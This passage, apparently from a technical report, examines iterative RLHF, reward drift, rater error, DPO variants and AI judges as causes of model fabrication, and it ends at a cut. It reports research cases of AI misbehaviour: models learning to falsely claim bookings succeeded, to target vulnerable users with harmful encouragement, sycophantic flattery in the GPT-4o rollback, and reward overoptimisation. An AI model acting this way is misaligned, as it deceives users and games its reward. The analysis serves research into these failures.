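Developers must also choose which model to optimise in each new round. They can continue from the latest policy, return to the original reference model, or start from a mixture of the policy's parameters from before and after the previous round. Continuing keeps the progress made in earlier rounds, while returning to the reference model discards any bad behaviour the policy has learned.

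Returning to the reference model was the most reliable choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. Policies that continued from the latest version overoptimised in the second round and didn't recover, with average gold scores no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Mixing the parameters gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most still didn't recover.

Wolf and colleagues blame the failure to recover on falling entropy, meaning the policy concentrates its probability on fewer and fewer answers. Training can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes gives, so once the alternatives become very rare, training has few chances to reinforce them.

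The formula for the ideal policy suggests another reason. Suppose the new reward model correctly gives needless apologies no bonus. If the KL penalty is still measured from the original reference model, the ideal policy goes back to apologising once in 10,000 answers. If the penalty is measured from the latest policy, the ideal policy keeps apologising 69% of the time, because the new reward neither encourages nor discourages apologies.

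### When the reward model is too simple

New comparisons can't fully correct a reward model that can't represent what raters want. In the earlier example, raters liked answers of about 200 words best, but the reward model could only learn a straight-line relationship between length and reward, so it pushed the policy from about 100 words to about 300. When the reward model is refitted to those longer answers, it pushes the policy back towards short ones. If each round uses only the latest comparisons, answer length can swing back and forth.

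Pooling the two rounds equally gives a slope of zero because the two sets of comparisons cancel out. This stops the swings but doesn't push the policy toward 200 words, which would require a reward model that can represent a preferred length.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study this interaction more generally. The policy's answers become the next reward model's training data, so changing the policy also changes the future reward. Standard training ignores this second effect. They derive a term that accounts for it, and for a reward model fitted to numerical quality ratings a simplified version is

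$$\text{correction} = -\,(r - U) \times \lVert \nabla r \rVert^2$$

Here $r$ is the answer's learned score and $U$ is its true quality. The last factor measures how strongly a training step on that answer would change its score. Adding the correction lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones.

Nobody knows $U$ for a real answer, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose an estimate based on the two most recent reward models. If refitting lowered an answer's score, the old reward model probably overrated it, so the estimate lowers its reward further.

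One small simulation refitted the reward model to exact quality scores throughout training. The policy trained this way reached the best possible answer, while the standard policy approached it and then drifted away. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and a larger reward model could substantially improve standard training.

Their language-model test was less decisive. They trained a one-billion-parameter policy for 500 rounds, with another language model supplying the preferences. An AI judge compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version with the estimated correction beat standard training 54.6% of the time. A version that used the simulated rater to compute the correction won 63.2% of the time, but developers wouldn't normally have that information. Developers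 who suspect this problem should probably try a larger reward model first.

### Cheaper repairs

Collecting human comparisons in every round is slow and expensive. Two methods try to update the reward model without them.

#### Reweighting the old comparisons

*Importance weighting* reuses the original comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the weight of a pair of answers $a$ and $b$ is

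$$w = \frac{\pi(a)\,\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy. With unlimited comparisons, this gives the same reward model as new comparisons of the current policy's answers would.

With limited data, the weights can become very uneven. In the apology example, a pair with one apology gets a weight of about 2,100, and an ordinary pair gets about 0.1. The two apology pairs among the 10,000 comparisons would carry about 80% of the total weight, so two raters' choices would largely determine the new reward model.

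Ackermann and colleagues avoid this by raising the weights to a small power, 0.001 in their main experiments. An apology pair then counts at most about 1% more than an ordinary pair, so very little of the original correction remains.

The method still improved results. A one-billion-parameter policy learned to summarise Reddit posts, and a gold model compared its summaries with reference summaries. Over three runs, the policy won 62.9% of the time with PPO and 73.6% with the full method, which refitted the reward model twice during training. However, the method also moves the starting point of the KL penalty to the latest policy whenever it refits the reward model. A separate single run tested this change by itself:

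| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model refitted once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model refitted twice | 71.7% |

Most of the gain seems to come from moving the KL reference. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty did not match the full method, so how the penalty changes during training matters as well as its size.

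#### Reading the policy's internal states

Huang and colleagues gave their reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. These states change as training changes the policy, and they may contain information about an answer that isn't in its wording. The researchers update only a small part of the reward model during training, which keeps the extra computation low.

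With this method, the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, won 38.2% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark, compared with 30.2% using a frozen reward model. Its answers were slightly shorter, so greater length does not explain the improvement. Updating the reward model without hidden states gave 31.8%, and replacing them with random noise gave 26.4%.

However, the reward model learns from its own scores. For each prompt, Huang and colleagues pair the answers it scores highest and lowest, then train the reward model to prefer the higher-scoring one. If it already overrates apologies, these pairs could strengthen the error. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%, but these came from a fixed dataset rather than from the optimised policy's answers.

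Neither method adds any human judgement. They may make better use of existing ratings, but they can't show that raters dislike a new kind of answer or were wrong about an old one.

### Why new labels don't remove a fabrication

In the earlier fabrication example, 60% of raters prefer a fabrication to an honest "I don't know", and one round of training at $\beta = 1$ raises the fabrication rate from 30% to 39%.

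The developers then collect new comparisons. Raters still can't check the claim, so 60% of them again prefer the fabrication, and the new reward model gives it the same advantage as before. New labels corrected the apology because the reward model had wrongly predicted that raters would prefer it, but the model's prediction that they prefer the fabrication is accurate, so new labels leave it in place.

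If the KL reference stays at the original model, each round produces the same ideal policy, but if it moves to the latest policy, each round multiplies the odds of fabrication by another 1.5.

| Rounds completed | Fixed KL reference | Moving KL reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 39% | 49% |
| 4 | 39% | 68% |
| 10 | 39% | 96% |

Ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ with a moving reference have the same effect as one round at $\beta = 0.1$. A penalty that looks strong in each round can therefore allow a lot of change overall.

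This creates a trade-off for Ackermann and colleagues' method. Moving the KL reference helped in their experiments, where a model supplied consistent labels and nobody could mistake a fabrication for the truth. With fallible raters, moving it would let rater error build up. Meta's social chatbots also used a moving reference, an average of the initial and later versions of the model.

Even with the original KL reference, fabrication may rise above 39% if the share of raters who prefer it grows. In Wen and colleagues' study, people approved more wrong answers after RLHF than before it. In this example, if fabrications became more persuasive and the share of raters who prefer them rose from 60% to 70%, the policy would fabricate half the time at $\beta = 1$.

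### Approval from live users

Companies can also collect feedback from the people who use their products. This feedback costs little and arrives continuously, which makes it attractive for repeated retraining. But users are often less able than paid raters to check an answer, since many of them ask because they don't know it.

#### Training on heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's assistant would react to a message with a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mixture of this reward and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on live users.

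| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. At the higher weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

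This was only partly reward drift. Users did give more hearts, and the predicted rate of hearts correlated with the actual rate at 0.95 across ten earlier models. The reward model predicted clicks well, but clicks were a poor measure of how useful the answers were.

Han and colleagues did not report how the training affected factual accuracy, but their description of the data gives some reason for concern. Users gave hearts to factual answers "perceived as correct", and the reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Users might well give more hearts to a convincing fabrication than to an honest refusal to answer.

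#### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account, saying that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with changes to memory and the use of newer data, this seems to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

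Before release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval.

That approval suggests rater error more than reward drift, because more thumbs-up data from similar users would probably have supported the same behaviour. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the new reward's effect, so we can't tell how much of the problem the new reward caused. The explanation also concerns flattery rather than invented facts. OpenAI had tests for hallucination at the time, but it used them mainly to track progress and only afterwards committed to letting such problems block a release.

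#### Learning to claim false success

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the hallucination feedback loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly sampled conversations from the current model, collected positive or negative ratings from simulated users, and retrained the model on those ratings.

In one task, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Over successive rounds, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to continue as if it had never tried to book, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea.

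Other language models played the users, so the experiment shows that this training can produce falsehoods but does not measure how often real users would reward them. The starting model's earlier safety training did not prevent the change. Similar problems appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues also simulated conversations in which a few vulnerable users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour while treating other users normally. A majority with good judgement doesn't prevent this, because a prompt can reveal what kind of user wrote it, and the model can learn to behave differently with each group. Paid raters are less exposed to this targeting, since the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

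Filtering the training data with another language model helped in some cases. In the booking task, it stopped the model from claiming false success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety data improved scores on standard safety tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the vulnerable-user task, even when that data made up 75% of the training data.

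### Reusing the model's own answers

Model-written answers can also enter the supervised fine-tuning that comes before reinforcement learning. OpenAI says it fine-tunes on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". Fabrications in those answers can therefore reach the next model even if every round restarts from a model that has had no preference training.

To retrain Meta's social chatbots, for example, Nie and colleagues have a model write several answers to each prompt taken from recent conversations. A reward model picks the highest-scoring answer, which becomes a training example for the next version if its score is above a threshold. They fine-tune each version from Llama 3.1, so it doesn't inherit its predecessor's parameters, but it does learn from answers that earlier models wrote and the reward model selected.

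This could quickly amplify a fabrication. In the fabrication example, choosing the best of four answers raises the rate from 30% to 76%. A new model that perfectly imitated those selected answers would also fabricate 76% of the time, and choosing the best of four of its answers would raise the rate above 99%. Real training sets also include human-written answers and other data, so the growth should be slower. But the reference model has still changed, and a fixed KL penalty measured from it no longer holds fabrication near its original rate.

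Meta's team tracks features such as length, emoji use and stock phrases to stop the selection from favouring them. A made-up fact may have no such visible feature, so catching it would require checking the selected answers.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, analyse repeated selection by two groups, a model's owner and its users. They prove that no such process based on the Bradley–Terry model can at once preserve diversity, give both groups equal influence and make the outcome independent of the starting model. The result concerns preferences rather than truth, but it suggests that repeated selection can't be relied on to remove the effects of a bad starting model.

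### Which links researchers have measured

The evidence for the hallucination feedback loop is stronger for its separate links than for the whole cycle.

| Link in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Raters approve fabrications they can't easily check | Measured with people by Hosking and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues |
| Training makes false answers more convincing to new raters | Measured with people after one round by Wen and colleagues |
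| Repeated rounds of approval make false claims more common | Measured with simulated users by Williams and colleagues |
| Human labels from later rounds increase fabrication further | Inferred from the links above |
| Reused answers carry fabrications into the next model | Inferred; Nie and colleagues document the reuse but not this effect |

A direct test would run several rounds with human raters and check a sample of answers against reliable sources after each round. It should compare fixed and moving KL references, because the theory predicts very different results for the two. It should also give one group of raters the evidence they need to check the answers. If fabrication rises only when raters lack that evidence, rater error is the likely cause.

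### Is frozen feedback to blame?

*Rethinking AI Alignment*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that hallucination and "moral drift" (convergence on exploitative or harmful behaviour) plausibly share one cause. The proposed cause is feedback collapse, in which training compresses complex human values into scores and then freezes them. As a remedy, the paper proposes training AI systems in social environments with peer critique, reputation and sanctions.

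Wolf and colleagues' results show that freezing contributes to reward drift. But it can't be the whole explanation for hallucination, since pretrained models fabricate before they receive any feedback. Compressed scores don't always increase hallucination either, since InstructGPT's training roughly halved made-up information on tasks where raters could check facts against the prompt.

Continuous feedback also does not reliably prevent either problem. The simulated users rated new conversations in every round, and the model still learned to lie about bookings and encourage harmful behaviour.

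The argument about compression is more convincing. A single score can hide the difference between a pleasant answer and a true one, and Meta's heart reactions are an extreme case. Separate scores for truth would help only if someone can judge the truth. The same limit applies to peer critique, because peers who share a misconception may penalise the person who corrects it.

Reputation could also help by allowing judgements to change once the consequences of an answer are known. A user who has just been told that a flight is booked may give a thumbs-up, but would rate the answer very differently after arriving at the airport without a ticket.

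## Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Instead of repeatedly refitting a reward model, developers can train without one by using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO is simpler than RLHF and needs less compute, but it doesn't remove reward drift, because the policy itself contains a learned reward. Rater errors in the comparisons also remain unless developers correct them before training.

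### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues combined RLHF's two steps, fitting a reward model and optimising against it, by solving the formula for the ideal policy for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \ln Z(x)$, and this uncomputable term cancels.

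DPO then replaces the ideal policy $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, $\pi$. If $w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $l$ is the rejected one, let

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x)}$$

The formula gives the rater's choice a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta})$. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising

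$$\text{loss} = -\ln\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

The policy doesn't have to write any answers during training. It only computes the probabilities of answers already in the dataset.

### The reward inside the policy

The quantity $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is an implicit reward. It is high for answers that training has made more likely, and developers can use it to rank answers as they would with a reward model's scores. Its average over the policy's own answers equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The average therefore rises as the policy moves away from that model, whether or not the answers improve, so developers can't use it to detect overoptimisation.

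The implicit reward can also generalise badly to new wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit rewards and separate reward models on the same data to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models scored 100%, while the implicit rewards scored about 2%, far worse than guessing.

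A separate reward model computes its score from its internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to reflect meaning. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one wording can lower it for another with the same meaning. The paraphrase test used only eight handwritten answers, so it shows an extreme case. In broader tests with models of up to 8 billion parameters, implicit rewards again did worse than separate reward models on paraphrases and translations. They did as well or better when the subject changed, such as from chat to maths or code.

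### Where the lost probability goes

The DPO loss depends only on the gap $\Delta$, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers 20% of the time each and other answers 60% of the time. The table shows two ways to reach the same loss at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Change in log-probability (preferred, rejected) | Preferred | Rejected | All other answers | Loss |
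|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.693 |
| +1, −3 | 54% | 1.0% | 45% | 0.513 |
| −2, −6 | 2.7% | 0.05% | 97% | 0.513 |

In the last row, the preferred answer is 7.4 times less likely than before. Nearly all the probability has moved to answers that no rater compared, yet the loss is as low as if training had worked.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". In one experiment, they trained small models on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten runs, OLMo-1B's probability of answering "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely.

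It also happened with full-length answers. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both answers in a pair were often refusals, and making the rejected one less likely also made the preferred one less likely. Removing pairs whose two answers had very similar internal representations prevented this, and worked better than adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred answer.

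Abstentions could fail in the same way, though Razin and colleagues did not test them. If a dataset pairs two versions of "I don't know", training might lower the probability of both and make fabrication more common, even though no rater preferred a fabrication.

A fall in the probability of preferred answers isn't always harmful. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on these answers first, so the policy can change only if some of their probability moves to other answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the fall on test data as well as training data, so developers should check which answers become more likely instead.

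### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, gave the first systematic evidence that DPO and related methods overoptimise. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries.

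As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence fitted about as well. With a small $\beta$, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, so even one full pass can be too long.

Larger models overoptimised less, and IPO with the largest model showed little or no decline. IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the two answers, whereas the DPO loss on a single comparison keeps falling as the gap grows. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't prevent the decline, so the policies were exploiting more than raters' preference for long answers.

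For models of the same size, the usual training measurements, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons, had no clear relationship with the win rate. Developers therefore need to test newly generated answers during training to detect a decline, as they would with RLHF.

#### Why fixed comparisons allow it

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the problem using an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody compares C. If the reference model gives all three equally often, the DPO loss is the same whether the policy splits its answers evenly between A and B or almost always gives C. RLHF's KL penalty would discourage the policy from moving to C, though a reward model that overrated C could still outweigh the penalty. In DPO, $\beta$ sets the size of the gap between compared answers but does not directly penalize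 moving probability to other answers.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) consider direct methods more prone to overoptimisation than RLHF. They propose reweighting the loss to account for the reference model's distribution. Rafailov and colleagues' experiment can't show whether direct methods are more prone to overoptimisation, because it included no PPO runs.

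#### A policy that is too simple

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can make a policy worse even with unlimited comparisons from raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

In their example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a third of the time. The policy has one adjustable parameter, and any change that raises the middle answer's probability also lowers the best answer's. Nearly all the comparisons are between the middle and worst answers. The middle answer usually wins, so DPO raises its probability. At $\beta = 1$, that probability rises to about 67%, while the best answer's falls to 9% and the average reward drops from 1 to 0.85.

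A separate reward model could learn from the few remaining comparisons that the best answer should score highest, and reinforcement learning would then move the policy in the opposite direction. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds variables to the loss so that the implicit reward can fit preferences the policy can't represent. It matched held-out human preferences better than DPO in their language-model tests.

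Real policies have billions of parameters, so the problem may be much milder in practice. DPO can also have an advantage over RLHF. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), when the policy can represent the ideal behaviour but a separate reward model can't represent the true reward, DPO remains optimal but RLHF may not.

### Comparing new answers during training

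Online DPO generates new answers from the current policy, labels them and trains on the resulting pairs. If training shifts probability to a bad answer that nobody has compared, that answer will start to appear in the new pairs, where a good labeller can reject it.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training separate policies for maths and chat. The semi-online version updated the answer-writing model only once every ten training steps.

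| Method | Maths accuracy (Math500) | Chat win rate (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

New answers made a large difference, but they didn't need to come from the latest policy. In the maths runs, the log-probabilities of preferred answers didn't fall much, so online training seems to reduce likelihood displacement.

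But online DPO needs a way to label the new answers, and for chat Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model. This brought back the component that DPO had removed, along with its errors. The reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so the policy's answers grew longer, and the researchers had to adjust for length when choosing which version to keep. Training on chat alone also reduced maths accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

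A smaller test favored offline DPO instead. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved a 9-billion-parameter model's average score on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. The paper attributes the weaker online result to a feedback loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's biases. The difference is small, but the explanation is consistent with the length problem above. Developers are still testing both methods. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes trials of each, and of combinations of the two, for a family of open models.

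### Do other loss functions help?

Researchers have proposed many changes to the DPO loss, but there is little evidence that these matter as much as the training data. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared 20 versions of the loss, including the original, on school maths problems, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each. None was significantly better than the original after correcting for the number of comparisons. The best version scored 4.1 points higher than the original, so the study could have missed a real benefit.

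SimPO, which drops the reference model and adjusts for length, was 11.5 points worse than DPO at this size but 2 points better with a 7-billion-parameter model. An online reinforcement learning method beat DPO by about 9 points at the smaller size. That comparison changed both the algorithm and the source of the answers, and none of these tests measured hallucination.

A more substantial change is to give each answer its own target, so that the loss no longer depends only on a gap. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, define an answer's reward as the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the normalising constant easy to calculate:

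$$Z = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,200. The loss then trains the model to make an answer at the 99th percentile about 9 times as likely as under the reference model, and a median answer about one-fifteenth as likely. If a good answer loses probability, its own part of the loss increases.

The method passed 32.7% of tests on a set of coding problems, compared with 30.2% for DPO, and showed less bias towards long answers in chat. But it needs a reward for every answer, usually from a reward model, so if the reward model scores an answer too highly, the target for that answer is still too high.

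### Correcting false preferences

None of these changes corrects rater error. In the earlier example where 60% of raters prefer a fabrication to an abstention, DPO with unlimited comparisons learns the same reward gap that a separate reward model would learn. At $\beta = 0.1$, it therefore raises the fabrication rate from 30% to 96%, as ideal RLHF does.

Factuality-trained DPO instead changes the comparisons used for training. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods. FactTune, by Tian and colleagues, used rankings based on factual accuracy, and FLAME, by Lin and colleagues, used separate rewards for factuality and for following instructions.

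Their own method, F-DPO, labels each answer as factual or hallucinated. If a rater preferred a hallucinated answer to a factual one, F-DPO reverses the preference. It also subtracts a constant from $\Delta$ whenever one answer is factual and the other isn't, so training widens the gap between them for longer.

Chaduvula and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label a public preference dataset and added invented false answers, which gave about 45,000 pairs. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini, also used as the judge, found to have noticeable factual errors.

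| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than standard DPO in all seven and better than the starting model in six. The exact rates are less trustworthy because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so a policy that learned its mistakes would look more accurate than it was. The researchers also balanced true and false answers in the data, which may have made the preferred answer false more often than usual and exaggerated the harm from standard DPO.

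However, a test with an answer key supports the main result. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the mislabelled pairs, while leaving DPO otherwise unchanged, reduced hallucination in all five models tested, for example from 8.0% to 3.6% in Qwen2.5-14B. This is the clearest evidence that rater error was causing some of the hallucinations.

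How well this works depends on how many fabrications the labeller catches. In the fabrication example, a labeller that treats abstentions as factual and swaps the pairs where it spots a winning fabrication has to catch more than a sixth of the winning fabrications to bring the fabrication's share of wins below 50%. If it catches only one in eleven, as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers did with errors in assertive answers, the share is still about 55%, and the policy fabricates about 73% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

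### Which fault each variant addresses

| Variant | Reward drift | Rater error |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed comparisons | Remains, in the implicit reward | Remains |
| IPO | Less overoptimisation in one set of experiments | Remains |
| Removing very similar pairs | Reduces likelihood displacement | Remains |
| A separate target for each answer | Targets likelihood displacement, but keeps the reward model's errors | Remains |
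| Online DPO | Can correct it if the new labels are sound | Copies the labeller's mistakes |
| F-DPO | Not tested | Corrects it where the factuality labels are right |

Developers could try to address both faults by using online DPO with factuality labels on the policy's new answers. Chaduvula and colleagues trained only on a fixed dataset, so they didn't test whether the labels would stay accurate as the policy changed. Human fact-checkers would struggle to keep up with answers generated throughout training, which is a strong reason to use language models as labellers even though they make errors.

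## Replacing human raters with AI judges and rubrics

AI judges can label the thousands of new answers a policy writes at every training step, which makes the fresh labels that correct reward drift much cheaper. But some of the judges' mistakes are hard to notice because the policy makes the same ones.

### Feedback guided by written principles

AI feedback replaces the human raters with an AI judge and keeps the rest of the usual pipeline. The judge reads a prompt, two answers and a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer, and picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model on these choices or use them directly for DPO.

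In 2022, Anthropic introduced a well-known version called constitutional AI, named after its list of principles, the constitution. The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers according to the principles, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. The model then compared answers to produce the preference data on harmlessness, while people still supplied the data on helpfulness.

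Written principles let developers see and change the standard they ask the judge to apply. But they give the judge no new facts, so telling it to choose the truthful answer doesn't help with a claim it cannot assess. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that AI feedback optimises the policy against one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

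A consistent judge can also amplify a bad preference. In the earlier fabrication example, 60% of raters chose the invented answer over "I don't know", which raised fabrication from 30% to 39% at $\beta = 1$. A judge with the same leaning but less noise might choose the invention 95% of the time, and training on its labels would raise fabrication to 89%. A judge that recognised the invention and rejected it 95% of the time would reduce fabrication to 2%.

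### Judges that reason before giving a verdict

A generative reward model is a language model that gives its verdict as text. An answer-only judge names the better answer, while a reasoning judge first writes out an analysis. Reasoning judges tend to score higher on fixed test pairs, so we might expect them to evaluate better during training too, and to reduce drift.

#### More accurate judges, worse policies

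In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this on creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had more votes. The gold judge then labelled further pairs to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned to imitate the gold verdicts, while the reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the right verdict.

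The researchers then used each small judge to train a policy through online DPO. Every ten steps, they saved some of the policy's stories. The gold judge compared these with stories from other policies and other points in training to produce Elo ratings.

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on the fixed test pairs. But the answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings:

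| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead at peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, which means that the gold judge would choose the answer-only judge's policy about two-thirds of the time.

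A separate set of ratings, on a different scale, followed the 4B policy and 4B judges in more detail. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. Over the same steps, its rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. This is substantial overoptimisation, since a 302-point drop means the gold judge would prefer the earlier version about 85% of the time. The policy trained by the answer-only judge peaked at 961. Individual readings are noisy (the reasoning judge's policy was at 577 ten steps before the end), but the same pattern appears across the eight settings, where policies lost an average of 130 points from peak to finish with reasoning judges and 60 with answer-only judges.

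#### Why a more accurate judge can be a worse reward

The accuracy test used stories written by people, but during training the judge compares stories written by the policy. As the policy changes, its stories become less like those in the test.

Which pairs a judge gets wrong also matters. Suppose that 5% of test pairs contrast a story that ends with a stock moral with one that doesn't, and the moral always makes the story worse. One judge makes random errors on 20% of all pairs. Another always chooses the story with the moral but gets every other pair right, so it's 95% accurate. A policy trained with the first judge learns to leave the moral out, because that judge still rejects it 80% of the time, while a policy trained with the more accurate judge learns to add a moral to every story.

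Raychev and colleagues make a similar point about DPO, where the effect of a wrong label on the policy depends on the pair it belongs to. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore push the policy in different directions. The judge also affects which pairs the policy learns from, because it compares each pair in both orders and the pair is dropped from training if the two verdicts cancel out.

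Raychev and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that reasoning adds a problem of its own. The reinforcement learning rewarded only the final verdict, so a judge could learn reasoning that gives the right verdict on familiar stories but fails on new ones. They did find that a reasoning judge taken from step 250 of its training produced a better policy than one from step 300, even though the later judge was more accurate (82.3% versus 79.2%).

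Judge size was a more reliable predictor, at least for answer-only judges. With a 4B policy, replacing a 4B answer-only judge with a 14B one raised the peak score from 1,488 to 1,719 on the scale used for the eight settings. Reasoning judges also benefited from size, but the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B one.

#### What the result depends on

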